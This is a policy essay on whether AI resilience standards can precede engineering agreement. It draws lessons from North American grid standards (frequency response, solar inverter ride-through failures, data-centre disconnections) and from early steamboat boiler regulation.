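# Can AI resilience standards be written before engineers agree on failures and tests?

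## What a technical standard needs, shown on grid frequency

A technical standard states requirements precisely enough for independent parties to check whether someone meets them. North American standards for electricity grids set how much power each operator must be able to call on when a large plant fails, and how much demand automatic switches must cut in an emergency. Companies that break them can be fined. The aim is resilience, the ability to keep an essential service running when components fail, or to restore it quickly.

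Artificial intelligence has no settled equivalent. Developers, regulators and researchers still dispute which events count as an AI failure, how to test for one, and how much failure to tolerate. Governments are writing binding rules anyway, so it matters whether a standard for AI resilience can work before engineers agree on those points. The form of the rules also matters, because writing a rule that requires a result takes different knowledge from writing one that prescribes how an organisation manages its risks.

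In a 2024 article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), the policy adviser Christopher Covino argued that Congress should regulate AI the way it regulated electricity after the 2003 blackout, with an industry body writing and enforcing the standards and a federal agency approving them and asking for new ones. He objected that American policy at the time put duties on the firms that deploy AI, such as banks and hospitals, and hardly any on the developers, which he likened to regulating the driver and ignoring the carmaker. He thought a conventional regulator had no chance in Washington, and he saw a possible starting point in the Frontier Model Forum, which AI developers had founded. He acknowledged that self-policing invites lax rules and capture by the industry, that Congress would have to find or create a technically competent overseer, and that the grid's own arrangement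 took decades to evolve.

The idea has since moved closer to government. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator, modeled on FINRA, to vet AI models with input from industry. FINRA is the private body that writes and enforces rules for American brokers under federal supervision. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) cites grid reliability as another field where Congress has used the same arrangement. Most of this debate concerns who would write the rules and who would supervise the writers, with less attention to what the rules could contain. On the grid, the rules rest on physics that engineers had worked out long before any regulator got involved.

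The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a nonprofit company, drafts the grid's standards, audits companies against them and investigates violations. According to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which supervises NERC in the United States, six regional bodies do much of the auditing. NERC's standards bind American companies only after FERC approves them, and FERC (2026) restated in March that it can also enforce them on its own. FERC has less power over drafting. It can order NERC to propose a standard on a specific matter, but Thomas points out that it cannot impose consequences if the response is inadequate, whereas the securities regulator can rewrite the rules of the bodies it supervises. He would give an AI supervisor both powers.

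### Four ingredients

An outsider can check compliance with a standard only if the standard has four parts. The first is a failure definition, which specifies the observable events or states that count as failure. The second is a measurable quantity that is relevant to that failure. The third is a test method that different laboratories can follow with consistent results. The fourth is an acceptance threshold, the measured value that separates a pass from a fail.

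These four depend on one another. A threshold of "95 per cent" means little if two laboratories using their own procedures would get 80 and 99 for the same system, and a perfectly repeatable test is no help if nobody can explain how a bad score relates to the harm. Grid frequency is a good example of all four working together, though it takes a little physics to explain.

### Why frequency falls when a power plant fails

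Alternating current in North America reverses direction in a cycle that repeats 60 times a second, or 60 hertz (Hz). Large generators in conventional power plants set this frequency by turning in step across a whole grid. They hold their speed as long as the plants supply as much power as customers draw. When a big plant disconnects, customers keep drawing the same power, and for the first few seconds the energy of motion stored in the remaining generators makes up the difference. Engineers call this stored energy the grid's inertia. As the generators give up some of it, they slow down and the frequency falls.

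How fast frequency falls at the start follows from a short formula, here in the simplified form of the one in NERC's *Fast Frequency Response Concepts and Bulk Power System Reliability Needs* (2020):

df/dt = −(lost power × 60) / (2 × H × S)

The left side is the rate of change of frequency, in hertz per second. S is the rated capacity of the spinning machines. H, the inertia constant, is the number of seconds a machine could deliver its full rated power using only the energy stored in its rotation. H times S is therefore the total energy stored at normal speed. *Inertia and the Power Grid* (Denholm, Mai and colleagues, 2020) gives a typical range for H of 2 to 7 seconds, with hydroelectric plants at the low end and gas plants at the high end. The 2 appears because the energy of a spinning mass is proportional to the square of its speed, so a machine that loses 1 per cent of its energy loses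 only about half a per cent of its speed. Multiplying by 60 converts that fraction to hertz.

Suppose a grid with 100 gigawatts (GW) of machines and an average H of 4 seconds loses a plant that was producing 1.2 GW. The top of the fraction is 1.2 × 60 = 72 and the bottom is 2 × 4 × 100 = 800, so frequency starts to fall at 0.09 Hz per second. Strictly, S should leave out the failed plant, which takes its own stored energy with it, but here that changes only the third decimal place. If nothing else happened, frequency would fall from 60 to 59.5 Hz in about five and a half seconds.

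Smaller grids have less time to respond when a plant fails. Denholm and colleagues work through an example with thirty identical 1 GW plants that have the same inertia constant. When one fails, frequency falls at 0.26 Hz per second and reaches 59.5 Hz in about two seconds. Many industrial motors use less power as they slow, and in this example the response of motors and other loads adds roughly 0.4 seconds.

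Nobody in the industry disputes this equation, but measuring the rate takes care. The usual method takes two frequency readings half a second apart. In one Texas event, frequency fell from 60.014 to 59.98 Hz in that time, a rate of 0.068 Hz per second. In a simulated event on the much larger western grid, the same method gave too low a rate, because a big system takes a moment to react and frequency fell fastest a few seconds later. NERC's paper advises caution with the half-second estimate and calls it poorly suited to grids with high inertia. A test method that works on one grid can therefore mislead on another, even when the physics is settled.

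### Reserves, load shedding and the largest loss

The stored energy only slows the fall in frequency. Within seconds, controls called governors detect the fall at the plants still running and open valves to let in more steam, gas or water. This works only if some plants are running below full output, so operators have to keep spare capacity. Further reserves then bring frequency back to 60 Hz over several minutes. Under a separate standard, which NERC described in a petition to FERC, an operator that has a large loss of supply must deploy its reserves and bring its measured imbalance back to defined values within a set recovery period.

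If all of that is too slow, relays automatically disconnect some customers to keep the rest supplied. Denholm and colleagues say this usually starts at 59.5 Hz, or 59.3 Hz on the Texan grid. NERC's *Automatic Underfrequency Load Shedding* requires planners designing these schemes to simulate a generation shortfall of up to 25 per cent of demand. They must show that frequency stays between two published curves for 60 seconds or until it settles between 59.3 and 60.7 Hz.

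Operators never want to reach that point, so they plan for the largest single loss they consider credible, usually the loss of a group of generating units or a major transmission line. The size of that loss is not proportional to the size of the grid. The western grid is more than twice the size of the Texas grid, but NERC has both grids plan for nearly the same loss, 2,850 megawatts (MW) in the west and 2,750 MW in Texas.

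NERC's *Frequency Response and Frequency Bias Setting* standard, BAL-003, has all four ingredients. It guards against frequency falling so far after a loss the grid should survive that customers start to be cut off. NERC sets two figures for each grid, the size of the loss and the largest permissible fall. For the western grid these are 2,850 MW and 0.280 Hz, a fall that leaves frequency comfortably above 59.5 Hz.

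The quantity measured is frequency response, the extra power in megawatts that an area supplies for each 0.1 Hz drop in frequency. The test uses real disturbances, which NERC selects for each year. Each balancing authority, the organisation that matches supply and demand in one area, typically compares the power flowing to neighbouring areas before and after each event, then divides the change by the change in frequency. It takes readings from about 16 seconds before the event and from about 20 to 52 seconds after it, and its result for the year is the median over all events. It may drop an event only if its data are corrupt or its control system was down. If it corrects for unusual loads in one event, it must do so in every event, so it cannot make the correction only when that helps its result.

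The threshold for the western grid is about 1,018 MW per 0.1 Hz, which is 2,850 divided by 0.280 and then by 10. Each balancing authority must provide a share of that total in proportion to its yearly generation and demand, so an authority with a tenth of the western generation and demand would have to provide about 102 MW per 0.1 Hz. Penalties can then depend on the size of the shortfall, with one band for shortfalls of up to 15 per cent and the most severe band for those above 45 per cent.

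The standard depends on judgement as well as physics, since someone had to decide that a loss of 2,850 MW is credible and a larger one is not. NERC also planned to lower the eastern grid's requirement gradually, from 1,015 towards 787 in yearly steps of 100, and to stop if measured response dropped by more than 10 per cent. NERC's 2020 paper warned that the largest credible loss might one day be many small generators tripping together, and failures of solar inverters have since borne out that concern.

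### Results, settings and paperwork

Requirements come in three broad types. A prescriptive requirement specifies a design, a setting or a test. An outcome-based requirement, which regulators often call performance-based, specifies the result and leaves the means open. A process-based, or management-based, requirement obliges an organisation to analyse, plan for, document and review its risks.

Grid standards mix outcome-based requirements with other kinds, sometimes within a single document. People who cite the grid as a model of hard numerical rules tend to have the outcome-based requirements in mind.

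| Requirement on the North American grid | Type |
|---|---|
| Achieve a yearly frequency response at least equal to the obligation (BAL-003) | Outcome-based |
| Enter the validated "frequency bias" figure into the control equation within the set period (BAL-003) | Prescriptive |
| Fit new generating plants with a governor that reacts once frequency strays by 0.036 Hz at most (a FERC rule of 2018) | Prescriptive |
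| Show in simulation that the load-shedding scheme survives a 25 per cent shortfall | Outcome-based, on a model |
| Reassess that scheme at least every five years, and review its performance within a year of certain large disturbances | Process-based |

Planners demonstrate the outcome of a load-shedding scheme on a computer model, because a live test would mean blacking out a quarter of a region. The result is only as good as the model, so the standard also imposes process duties, without which the numerical outcome would be hard to believe. Planners must keep a database of the equipment, share it with neighbouring planners within 30 days of a request, and write a corrective plan if the design falls short.

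NERC sorts its requirements differently. Its *Results-Based Reliability Standard Development Guidance* calls for a mix of three kinds. Performance-based requirements set a reliability outcome, risk-based requirements reduce a stated risk to a tolerable level, and competency-based requirements set the minimum capabilities an organisation needs to do its job. The first kind closely matches "outcome-based". The other two don't fit any single category in the general scheme, since a risk-based requirement could specify a relay setting or a yearly review, provided it names the risk.

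All three kinds follow a four-part template: who, under what conditions (if any), shall do what, to achieve what result. For competencies, "shall do what" becomes "shall have what capability". In the main requirement of BAL-003, the "who" is each balancing authority or group of them, the condition is the year's selected disturbances, the action is to deliver at least the obligated response, and the result is enough response across the whole grid to hold frequency within bounds. The template is surprisingly hard to fill in. A sentence such as "developers shall ensure that their models are safe" specifies only the "who".

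Drafters have to judge how much detail a standard needs. NERC's *Results Based Standards* tells them to concentrate on the "what" and leave out the "how", unless a detail is itself necessary for reliability. It also warns that requirements at too high a level provide accountability "only when harm occurs". This is a problem for rules that specify only an outcome, when that outcome is a rare disaster. BAL-003 avoids this problem because ordinary disturbances happen every year and show how the grid would cope with a much worse one. It is far from obvious that AI has a similar stream of small, informative failures. Older industries have better evidence than the grid does on which type of requirement reduces harm.

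### A vote is not the same as agreement among engineers

NERC approves its standards by ballot. Under its *Standard Processes Manual*, at least 75 per cent of the ballot pool must respond, and two-thirds of the votes, weighted to give each industry segment equal influence, must be in favour. No two interest groups may dominate the process, and no single group may block a standard. Negative votes without comments do not count, and neither do abstentions. Anyone the standards materially affect may take part, and NERC may not unreasonably restrict membership on grounds of technical qualification.

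That is procedural consensus. It makes the rules legitimate to the people who have to follow them and brings out practical objections early. Engineering consensus is broad agreement among practitioners on what counts as failure, what causes it and how to test for it. *NERC Reliability Standard Balloting Summary* (2026), from New York State's reliability council (NYSRC), records a July 2026 vote on revised rules for how solar plants, batteries and similar equipment ride through disturbances. FERC had approved the previous version only a year earlier. The revision passed with 88.12 per cent, with NYSRC voting against it. The percentage measures how widely the industry supported the text, but it doesn't show whether the remaining objections were about cost, wording or the engineering.

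In *Mandatory Reliability Standards for the Bulk-Power System* (2007), the order that first made grid reliability standards binding, FERC insisted that a standard must do more than reflect agreement around the "lowest common denominator". An AI standards body could adopt NERC's voting rules within months and have a respectable way of approving documents, but its members might still disagree about what a failure is.

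NERC is also reforming its balloting process. Henry, in *Modernization of Standards Processes and Procedures Task Force*, traces the reform to trouble with recent projects on inverters and winter preparedness, and to older difficulties in keeping up with cybersecurity and technology. Mitchell (2026) reports in *NERC’s MSPP Initiative Moves from Recommendation to Implementation* that the board accepted proposals in February for streamlined balloting and faster routes for urgent standards. NERC may also receive little sustained scrutiny. Macey, Welton and Wiseman (2024) observe in *Grid Reliability in the Electric Era* that public scrutiny of the organisation faded along with memories of the deadly Texas blackout of 2021. Anyone proposing a NERC for AI should probably expect both slow drafting and little outside attention. Slow drafting would hurt more in AI because the field changes faster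 than power engineering.

### Forty years of voluntary rules

The grid's standards were voluntary for most of their history. *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (First and Faugust, 2025), written from inside FERC's legal office, traces that history. Utilities formed a committee in 1962 to write operating guides for their interconnected lines. A major blackout hit the northeast in 1965, and in 1968 the industry founded the council that later became NERC. The council's criteria relied on peer pressure and on each company's interest in having reliable neighbours.

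By 1997 a NERC panel was recommending mandatory standards, arguing that competition was changing the industry. Bills to require them failed in Congress for years. Then in August 2003 a blackout cut power to more than 50 million people in eight states and parts of Canada and cost about $10 billion. Investigators found that companies had violated NERC's voluntary standards and that the violations had contributed directly to the blackout. Congress passed a law providing for mandatory standards in 2005, and the first ones took effect in June 2007.

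Many of those first standards were flawed. NERC had submitted 107. FERC approved 83, but in the same order required significant improvements to 56 of them, and it left the other 24 pending until it had more information. FERC's policy was to approve a flawed standard if it was enforceable and order the repairs separately, so that companies had to comply in the meantime.

BAL-003 was one of the flawed standards. The 2007 version covered frequency response but did not define how much the grid needed, and FERC told NERC to work that out. Three years later, FERC had to set a deadline for this in its *Order Setting Deadline for Compliance* (2010). In January 2014, FERC approved a version with a numerical obligation, and the obligation took effect in April 2016, nine years after FERC first made the standard mandatory.

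This history gives some support to the case for binding AI rules soon, since it shows that a regulator can enforce a standard whose central threshold is still missing. But during those nine years NERC was looking for a number in an agreed unit, and utilities already surveyed the quantity and understood its physics. For many AI risks, rule-writers would first have to choose the unit.

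## Solar inverters and the grid rules that did not fit them

Engineers wrote the grid's frequency rules around large spinning generators, which solar plants don't have. Solar panels produce direct current, and electronic devices called inverters convert it into alternating current in step with the grid. When a short circuit disturbs the grid, a spinning generator's mass and magnetic field determine how it reacts, whereas an inverter's reaction depends mostly on its settings. By 2016 California had connected thousands of megawatts of solar power under a standard with precise numerical thresholds, but those thresholds did not prevent a large failure.

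### The Blue Cut fire

On the morning of 16 August 2016, a wildfire broke out in the Cajon Pass in southern California and spread towards a corridor of five high-voltage lines. By the end of the day it had caused 15 faults, meaning short circuits or similar failures, on those lines. NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) reconstructs the worst one. At 11:45, two conductors of a 500-kilovolt line shorted together. Protective equipment cleared the fault as designed, in two and a half cycles of the alternating current, or about 42 milliseconds. No solar plant lost its connection to the grid, but solar output still fell by 1,178 MW.

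The largest share, about 700 MW, disconnected because of a false frequency reading. An inverter must track the grid's voltage wave closely, using a control called a phase-locked loop that also estimates frequency. A short circuit distorts the wave and can shift it abruptly forwards or backwards. At 60 Hz, the wave advances 360 degrees in a sixtieth of a second. If it jumps back 18 degrees during that time, it advances only 342 degrees, and a device that measured over that single cycle would report 57 Hz.

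Manufacturers had set these inverters to disconnect within 10 milliseconds of a reading of 57 Hz or below, and to stay off for about five minutes. The true frequency of the western grid never fell below 59.867 Hz, well above the 59.5 Hz at which relays start to cut off customers. The manufacturers later played recordings of the fault from nearby substations into their inverters. One model again measured a frequency far below the real one and very close to the 57 Hz setting.

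About 450 MW more stayed connected but stopped delivering current, because the inverters were set to pause whenever voltage left the range of 90 to 110 per cent of normal. Engineers call this momentary cessation. The voltage recovered almost at once, but the plants took about two minutes to return to full output. A further 100 MW tripped on internal overcurrent protection, and the manufacturers had not yet found out why when NERC published its report. These rounded figures add up to slightly more than the total, which is itself uncertain because it came from a control system that took a reading about every four seconds. NERC thought the real loss might have been larger.

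### Two misreadings of one standard

The relevant standard, PRC-024-2, had taken effect eleven weeks earlier. It governed the settings of protective relays, the devices that disconnect a generator to save it from damage. It defined a range of voltages and frequencies in which the relays must not disconnect the generator. On the western grid, a generator had to stay connected for at least three minutes at 59.4 Hz, 7.5 seconds at 57.8 Hz, and three quarters of a second at 57.3 Hz. For 57 Hz and below, the standard's table listed "instantaneous trip".

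Because the standard is about staying connected, that entry makes most sense as a permission. Below 57 Hz, the owner may disconnect without waiting in order to protect the equipment. Many inverter manufacturers read it as a requirement and programmed their products to disconnect at once. NERC's investigators recommended considering a revision to clarify that the area outside the curves meant "may trip" and not "must trip".

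Manufacturers and plant owners also reasoned that inverters could pause in the zone where tripping was forbidden, because a paused inverter is still electrically connected. Some grid connection contracts explicitly allowed this. The rule's drafters had used terms for rotating machines and traditional relays, and a rotating machine has no equivalent of momentary cessation.

Of the four ingredients of a standard, PRC-024-2 had thresholds, specified to a tenth of a hertz, but its failure definition omitted a kind of failure that only the new equipment could have. It also lacked a usable test method, since it did not say how long a device must observe the wave to get a valid frequency reading. That omission does little harm with a heavy spinning generator, because it cannot change speed by 3 Hz in a few milliseconds.

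### Why so many plants failed together

The lost plants had no common owner or site, but many shared settings based on another standard, IEEE 1547. The engineers' association IEEE had issued it in 2003 for generators below 10 MW on local distribution lines. A major worry on such lines is islanding, where a small generator keeps a section of line live after the utility has cut it off. IEEE 1547 therefore favoured quick disconnection, which is the opposite of what the main transmission grid needs.

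The conflict reached large solar plants through product certification. Solar developers are not utilities, so the National Electric Code applied to them and required inverters certified to UL 1741, whose tests covered many of the IEEE 1547 recommendations. Developers of large plants therefore had to buy inverters certified to rules that contradicted PRC-024-2, and manufacturers used the small-generator values as defaults.

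This is a correlated failure, in which many systems fail at once because they share a component, supplier, setting or flaw. It undermines the planners' figure for the largest credible loss, which on the western grid is 2,850 MW. NERC's investigators simulated a transmission fault in California and found that it could pull voltage below 90 per cent at inverters totalling about 7,200 MW of capacity. The simulations suggested that the grid could still avoid cutting off customers if paused inverters restored their output within five seconds, so the size of the credible loss depended on a setting in other companies' software.

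### Known causes, unrepaired plants

In one simple repair, the manufacturer of the inverters that had misread the frequency agreed with California's grid operator to add a delay of five seconds before disconnecting for low frequency and two seconds for high. Both delays are much longer than the distortion from a 42-millisecond fault.

Pausing was harder to fix. At least one manufacturer estimated that 40 per cent of its installed inverters would need major modification or replacement before they could keep delivering current at low voltage. Some other manufacturers had gone out of business, and test laboratories that had certified inverters five years earlier no longer existed. These obstacles came up repeatedly in arguments over the next decade.

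Once Southern California Edison and the state's grid operator knew what to look for, they found other losses like the one during the fire. By May 2017 they had identified eleven such losses, including four on the day of the fire. One event in February involved a loss of 543 MW, and another in May involved 579 MW. NERC recommended an alert to the industry and kept publishing reports as similar events occurred.

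Earlier reports did not get the plants repaired. On 10 April 2023 a fault on a 345-kilovolt line cleared normally in 3.5 cycles, and nine solar plants in southwest Utah lost a total of 921 MW, more than 57 per cent of the utility area's solar output. *2023 Southwest Utah Disturbance* (2023), by NERC and WECC, the regional body for the western grid, is shorter than earlier reports because NERC had already documented every cause its investigators could identify. Manufacturers had developed corrections for many of the faults, but nobody had installed them. Seven of the nine plants, with 681 MW of the loss, used inverters from one manufacturer.

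At one Utah plant, nearly every inverter had its ride-through settings disabled, so it could not keep operating during a disturbance as those settings would allow. At another, the owner's list of settings differed from the one the manufacturer had recorded at commissioning, and neither the owner nor the manufacturer knew which was right. The data kept at two plants was so poor that investigators could not say why those plants failed.

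By then NERC had updated the relay standard to PRC-024-3, but it still covered only voltage and frequency protection. Nearly all the trips in Utah had other causes, such as a phase-locked loop failing to track the grid's voltage wave. It was also unclear how the standard's voltage limits applied to inverters, because an instantaneous peak and a one-cycle average can give different readings of the same disturbance. An owner could have followed the standard and still lost the whole plant to an ordinary fault. NERC and WECC concluded that the grid needed a performance-based standard requiring generators to stay connected, whatever the internal cause of a trip.

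### Order 901 and the new standard

In October 2023, FERC's Order 901 required NERC to write inverter standards on data sharing, the validation of computer models, planning studies and performance, in stages up to November 2026. The performance rules were due first, by 4 November 2024. In the order, FERC cited twelve NERC reports on inverter behaviour and remarked that the industry had known about the problem since at least 2016.

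NERC met that deadline with difficulty. The ride-through standard, PRC-029-1, failed its third ballot. The board then used a special power that applies when members vote down a standard FERC has ordered. It held a technical conference, and the standard passed on the fourth ballot. FERC approved the standard in July 2025 in Order 909, *Reliability Standards for Frequency and Voltage Protection Settings and Ride-Through* (2025).

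PRC-029-1 first corrects the definition of failure. To ride through, a plant must stay connected and keep operating, so pausing inside the zone no longer counts as success. The standard then sets how long a plant must keep operating at each level of voltage and frequency, and requires it to ride through up to four separate voltage deviations within ten seconds. It applies to frequency changes of up to 5 Hz per second, compared with 0.09 Hz per second in the earlier example of a failed power plant. The relay rules remain in PRC-024-4, mainly for spinning machines. NERC therefore replaced a prescriptive requirement with an outcome-based one for inverters, and kept the prescriptive one where it had worked.

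Under the new standard, plants already in service can obtain an exemption from any part of the requirements that their hardware cannot meet, even with changes to software or settings. The exemption ends when the owner replaces that hardware. Several clean energy trade groups told FERC that six of their members alone operated more than 26 GW of plants that would need one.

Some objectors thought the exemption was too generous, and others thought it was too narrow. Louisiana's utility regulator thought it favoured owners of old equipment at the expense of reliability, and pointed out that nobody would know its effect before 2028 or 2029. The wind developer Ørsted wanted FERC to send the whole standard back because projects with equipment already on order would miss the cut-off for exemptions. The trade groups counted 22.1 GW of such projects and cited a 600 MW wind farm in Oklahoma that faced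 a delay of up to two years and an extra cost of $551 million.

Some offshore wind farms also had a physical problem. They send power ashore as direct current, and when a fault blocks it, a device called a chopper burns off the surplus as heat. The developer Invenergy says a chopper can do this for about two seconds before it has to shut down, and Ørsted says it may then need between half an hour and five hours to cool. Four voltage dips in ten seconds are therefore a serious difficulty.

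New York's reliability council found a drafting error in the frequency section. It argued that the section, read literally, requires a plant to keep running indefinitely at any voltage, even zero. FERC called the standard sufficiently clear and declined to order a correction, but encouraged NERC to consider small changes and to use discretion in enforcement. That may well be workable on the grid, where everyone involved knows that no plant can deliver power at zero voltage, although manufacturers had also read PRC-024-2 literally.

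FERC approved the standard anyway, as it had done with flawed standards in 2007, and gave NERC a year to deal with choppers, long-lead projects and the evidence owners must supply for an exemption. PRC-029-1 is enforceable from 1 October 2026, according to Texas RE (2026), the regional body for Texas. *August 2026 NERC Update* (Henry, 2026) reports that the revised version, PRC-029-2, passed its final ballot on 7 August. Three days later, NERC posted a guide to enforcement discretion for PRC-029-1. The consultancy TRC says the drafters wanted the revision in force by 1 October too, subject to FERC's approval.

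Owners of existing plants have 12 months to request exemptions, or until about October 2027 if the period starts with enforcement. NERC must report on the effect of the exemptions 18 months after that, around spring 2029. FERC approved the standards on data and models in February 2026, according to Henry's *IBR Standards Under FERC Order 901*, and those on planning and operational studies were due in November.

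### Requirements in 2022, procedures in 2026

While NERC was still gathering reports, IEEE produced IEEE 2800-2022, a voluntary standard for large inverter plants on the transmission grid. Some grid operators have adopted parts of it. The standard specifies what a plant must be able to do. The companion document on how to check this, IEEE 2800.2, came four years later. IEEE authorised work on it in May 2021, approved the text in February 2026 and published it on 30 June 2026 (IEEE, 2026). It covers the equipment, conditions, tests and modelling methods for verifying a whole plant, but it is a recommended practice, which is a weaker category than a standard.

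| Document | What it specifies | Status |
|---|---|---|
| PRC-024-2 | When relays may disconnect a generator | Binding from June 2016, since replaced |
| IEEE 2800-2022 | What an inverter plant must be able to do | Voluntary |
| PRC-029-1 | Continued operation within set limits | Binding, enforceable from October 2026 |
| IEEE 2800.2-2026 | How to verify that a plant meets IEEE 2800 | Recommended practice |

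The procedures still do not quite match the law, because they test for compliance with IEEE 2800, while the binding rule is NERC's PRC-029-1. Several commenters on Order 909 preferred the IEEE text, which they considered more detailed, and the Western Interconnection Regional Advisory Body proposed counting full compliance with IEEE 2800 as compliance with NERC's standard. FERC left the choice to NERC, which had borrowed some of the IEEE terminology but declined to adopt the rest of the standard. NERC called its own standard stricter, although it had dropped ride-through criteria tougher than IEEE's after industry objections.

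So engineers can write useful requirements before they have an agreed test. It helped in this case that nobody disputed the physics. Investigators explained most of the Blue Cut losses within ten months, and manufacturers could use recorded waveforms to reproduce the false reading on their own equipment. Faults on transmission lines are also common, and each one serves as an unplanned test of every plant nearby if somebody records it. One of the standards that accompany PRC-029-1 therefore requires monitoring equipment. Another addresses the finding from Utah with a process requirement that owners investigate and correct unexpected behaviour.

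However, companies installed equipment for years under a rule that missed the main ways the equipment could fail, and much of that equipment now qualifies for exemption. In Utah, plants' settings had not matched their design. Louisiana's regulator wanted owners to document that the two matched, but FERC did not require it. It is still unknown whether PRC-029-1 reduces the losses, because it has been enforceable only since October.

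### Data centres repeat the pattern

The same thing is now happening on the demand side of the grid. Large data centres monitor the voltage they receive and switch to their own backup power when it looks abnormal. On 10 July 2024, 60 of them in Virginia did so at the same time and took about 1,500 MW of demand off the grid. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts*, the load stayed off the grid for hours because, after several faults in quick succession, the backup systems at many sites do not return to grid power until someone switches them by hand. A loss of similar size followed in February 2025.

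The largest sudden disconnection of data centres so far came at 7:56 on the morning of 22 July 2026. PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and a large surrounding region, reports that a mechanical failure put a 230-kilovolt line out of service and that the fault cleared normally. Data centres drawing 2,970 MW promptly disconnected. This raised the voltage, which caused a second group drawing 1,099 MW to disconnect. PJM measured a fall in total demand from 99,984 to 96,205 MW. A loss of demand pushes frequency up, so operators had to reduce generation quickly. They restored the balance within nine minutes, well inside the 30 minutes allowed. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, compared the data centres with early solar inverters, whose settings also made them disconnect during minor disturbances.

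Six days before the event, FERC had ordered NERC to file a first set of standards for data centres by 31 December and a plan for further ones by March 2027 (*Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration*, 2026). NERC had asked for better models, studies and protection in a May alert, but an alert is not an enforceable standard (Utility Dive, 2026).

NERC has reversed the order it followed with inverters. The guidance for the first phase, reproduced in Henry's August update, is to focus on processes and leave out "technical specifics that are still evolving". The August drafts would require grid companies to study each new data centre before it connects. Owners would have to disclose the settings that determine when a site disconnects and how it recovers, update that information at least every 13 months, follow operators' instructions, and help record faults. The drafts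 include no minimum voltage or frequency that a data centre must ride through. PJM expects those numbers in 2027. A NERC working group has already recommended national voltage requirements adapted from those in Texas.

This seems a reasonable response to incomplete knowledge. These process-based rules produce the recordings and settings data that drafters need to set a sound threshold, and they avoid another table that manufacturers could misread. But they would not have kept any data centre connected on 22 July. Every site built before the thresholds are set may also become a candidate for exemption, and the local utility, Dominion, had 40 GW of data-centre power under contract by the end of 2024. David Souder, who directs system operations at PJM, pointed out that requirements have to be in place before the load connects.

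The first phase moved quickly. NERC's standards committee authorised the work in March 2026, and the rules passed their final ballot by mid-October. Walton (2026), in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, reports that they would cover sites of 50 MW or more connected at 100 kilovolts or above. On 21 October, NERC petitioned FERC for the power to register data-centre owners and operators (Troutman Energy Report, 2026). It submitted its proposed requirements in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

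According to PJM (2026), NERC presented the data-centre rules and its balloting reform together in a letter to chief executives, and it put the revised procedures to a ballot from 16 to 26 October. Faster ballots would have helped with the inverters only to a limited extent, because drafting and voting under FERC's order took about one of the more than ten years between the Blue Cut fire and the first day on which NERC could enforce PRC-029-1. More than seven of those years passed before FERC ordered a standard at all, and nearly two more passed between NERC's filing and enforcement. The data-centre rules went from authorisation to final ballot in seven months under the old procedures, largely because the drafters reused existing process language and postponed the ride-through numbers.

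## How rules for boilers, houses and factories performed

NERC's first rules for data centres require studies and records because the voltage and frequency limits are not ready. Governments have legislated before without having technical limits ready. In the nineteenth century Congress prescribed tests and fittings for steamboat boilers while people still disagreed about why boilers exploded. In 1991 New Zealand told builders what a building had to achieve and left the methods to them. Around the same time, several American states began requiring factories to write plans for using fewer toxic chemicals.

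### Steamboat boilers

*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) cites an estimate that exploding steamboats killed about 3,270 Americans between 1816 and 1848. After the steamboat Helen McGregor blew up near Memphis in 1830, killing about 60 people, the House of Representatives ordered an investigation. The Treasury paid for experiments at the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for applied science. From 1831 to 1836, a team there tested boilers and blew some up in a quarry outside the city.

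The experiments ruled out two popular explanations of boiler explosions. The team found that water in an overheated boiler did not split into hydrogen and oxygen, contrary to the common belief that it did and that the hydrogen then exploded. Injecting water into a boiler full of very hot, dry steam lowered the pressure, and injecting more lowered it further, whereas others had thought the water would flash into vapour at enormous pressure. The team also showed that a boiler can explode without any sudden rise in pressure, which suggests that a weak one could burst in ordinary use.

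Hardly anyone on the rivers heard about this. The Institute printed 500 copies of the report and published it in its journal, but the old arguments continued. The Commissioner of Patents did not circulate long extracts from the report until 1849, in a print run of 10,000. Rivermen did know from experience that explosions tended to happen when the water in the boiler was low, and usually at or near the dock. Crews kept up steam at a landing to save time, but the pump that fed the boiler ran off the main shaft and stopped when the boat did. The water level then dropped and the fire weakened the exposed metal.

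The U.S. Congress passed its first steamboat safety law in 1838, soon after the Moselle exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. The law required inspectors to be "skilled and competent" and to have no financial interest in making engines or boilers. But it gave them no criteria for judging a boiler, and their only pay was a $5 fee from the owner of each boat. Many inspections were cursory and some were fraudulent. Langlois and colleagues consider even a careful visual inspection nearly useless without a pressure test. The law also tried to hold owners responsible for explosions by making an explosion initial evidence of negligence in court. Few victims sued, partly because many owners had no money to pay damages.

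Congress tried again in 1852. *Steamboat Act of 1852*, an encyclopedia entry, counts over 700 deaths in seven explosions during the eight months before the act, though the figures in Langlois and colleagues imply only about 240 on the western rivers in all of 1852. The causes of explosions were still in dispute, which *Gently Down the Stream* (2002) lists among the obstacles Congress faced. The new law set up a federal inspection service, paid by the government, that could license engineers and pilots. It capped working pressure at 110 pounds per square inch and required inspectors to test each boiler every year with water at one and a half times its working pressure.

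Inspectors can use this proof test without a theory of why boilers explode. The test uses water, which hardly compresses and so stores little energy. A weak boiler leaks or splits, where steam would have blown it apart. In a thin cylinder, the stress around the circumference equals pressure × radius ÷ thickness. A typical western boiler was 42 inches across, with iron a quarter of an inch thick. At the legal maximum of 110 pounds per square inch, the stress in the iron was 110 × 21 ÷ 0.25, or 9,240 pounds per square inch. In the test it was half as much again, or 13,860. A boiler that passed would therefore have to lose at least a third of its strength before it burst at its working pressure. The inspector does not need to know whether poor iron, a bad rivet or rust is the most likely weakness, because the test strains all of them at once. People do have to agree that bursting is the failure,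 and that a boiler which withstands a high pressure will also withstand a lower one.

The test has gaps. Iron that holds a given pressure when cold may fail at that pressure when overheated, and a boiler can corrode or crack before the next yearly inspection. An engineer could also run the boiler above its rated pressure. Congress addressed some of these gaps with separate rules, including requirements for an adequate supply of feed water and a safety valve in a locked case that the crew could not tamper with. Like the test, the water rule did not depend on agreement about why boilers exploded, since the link between low water and explosions was well known.

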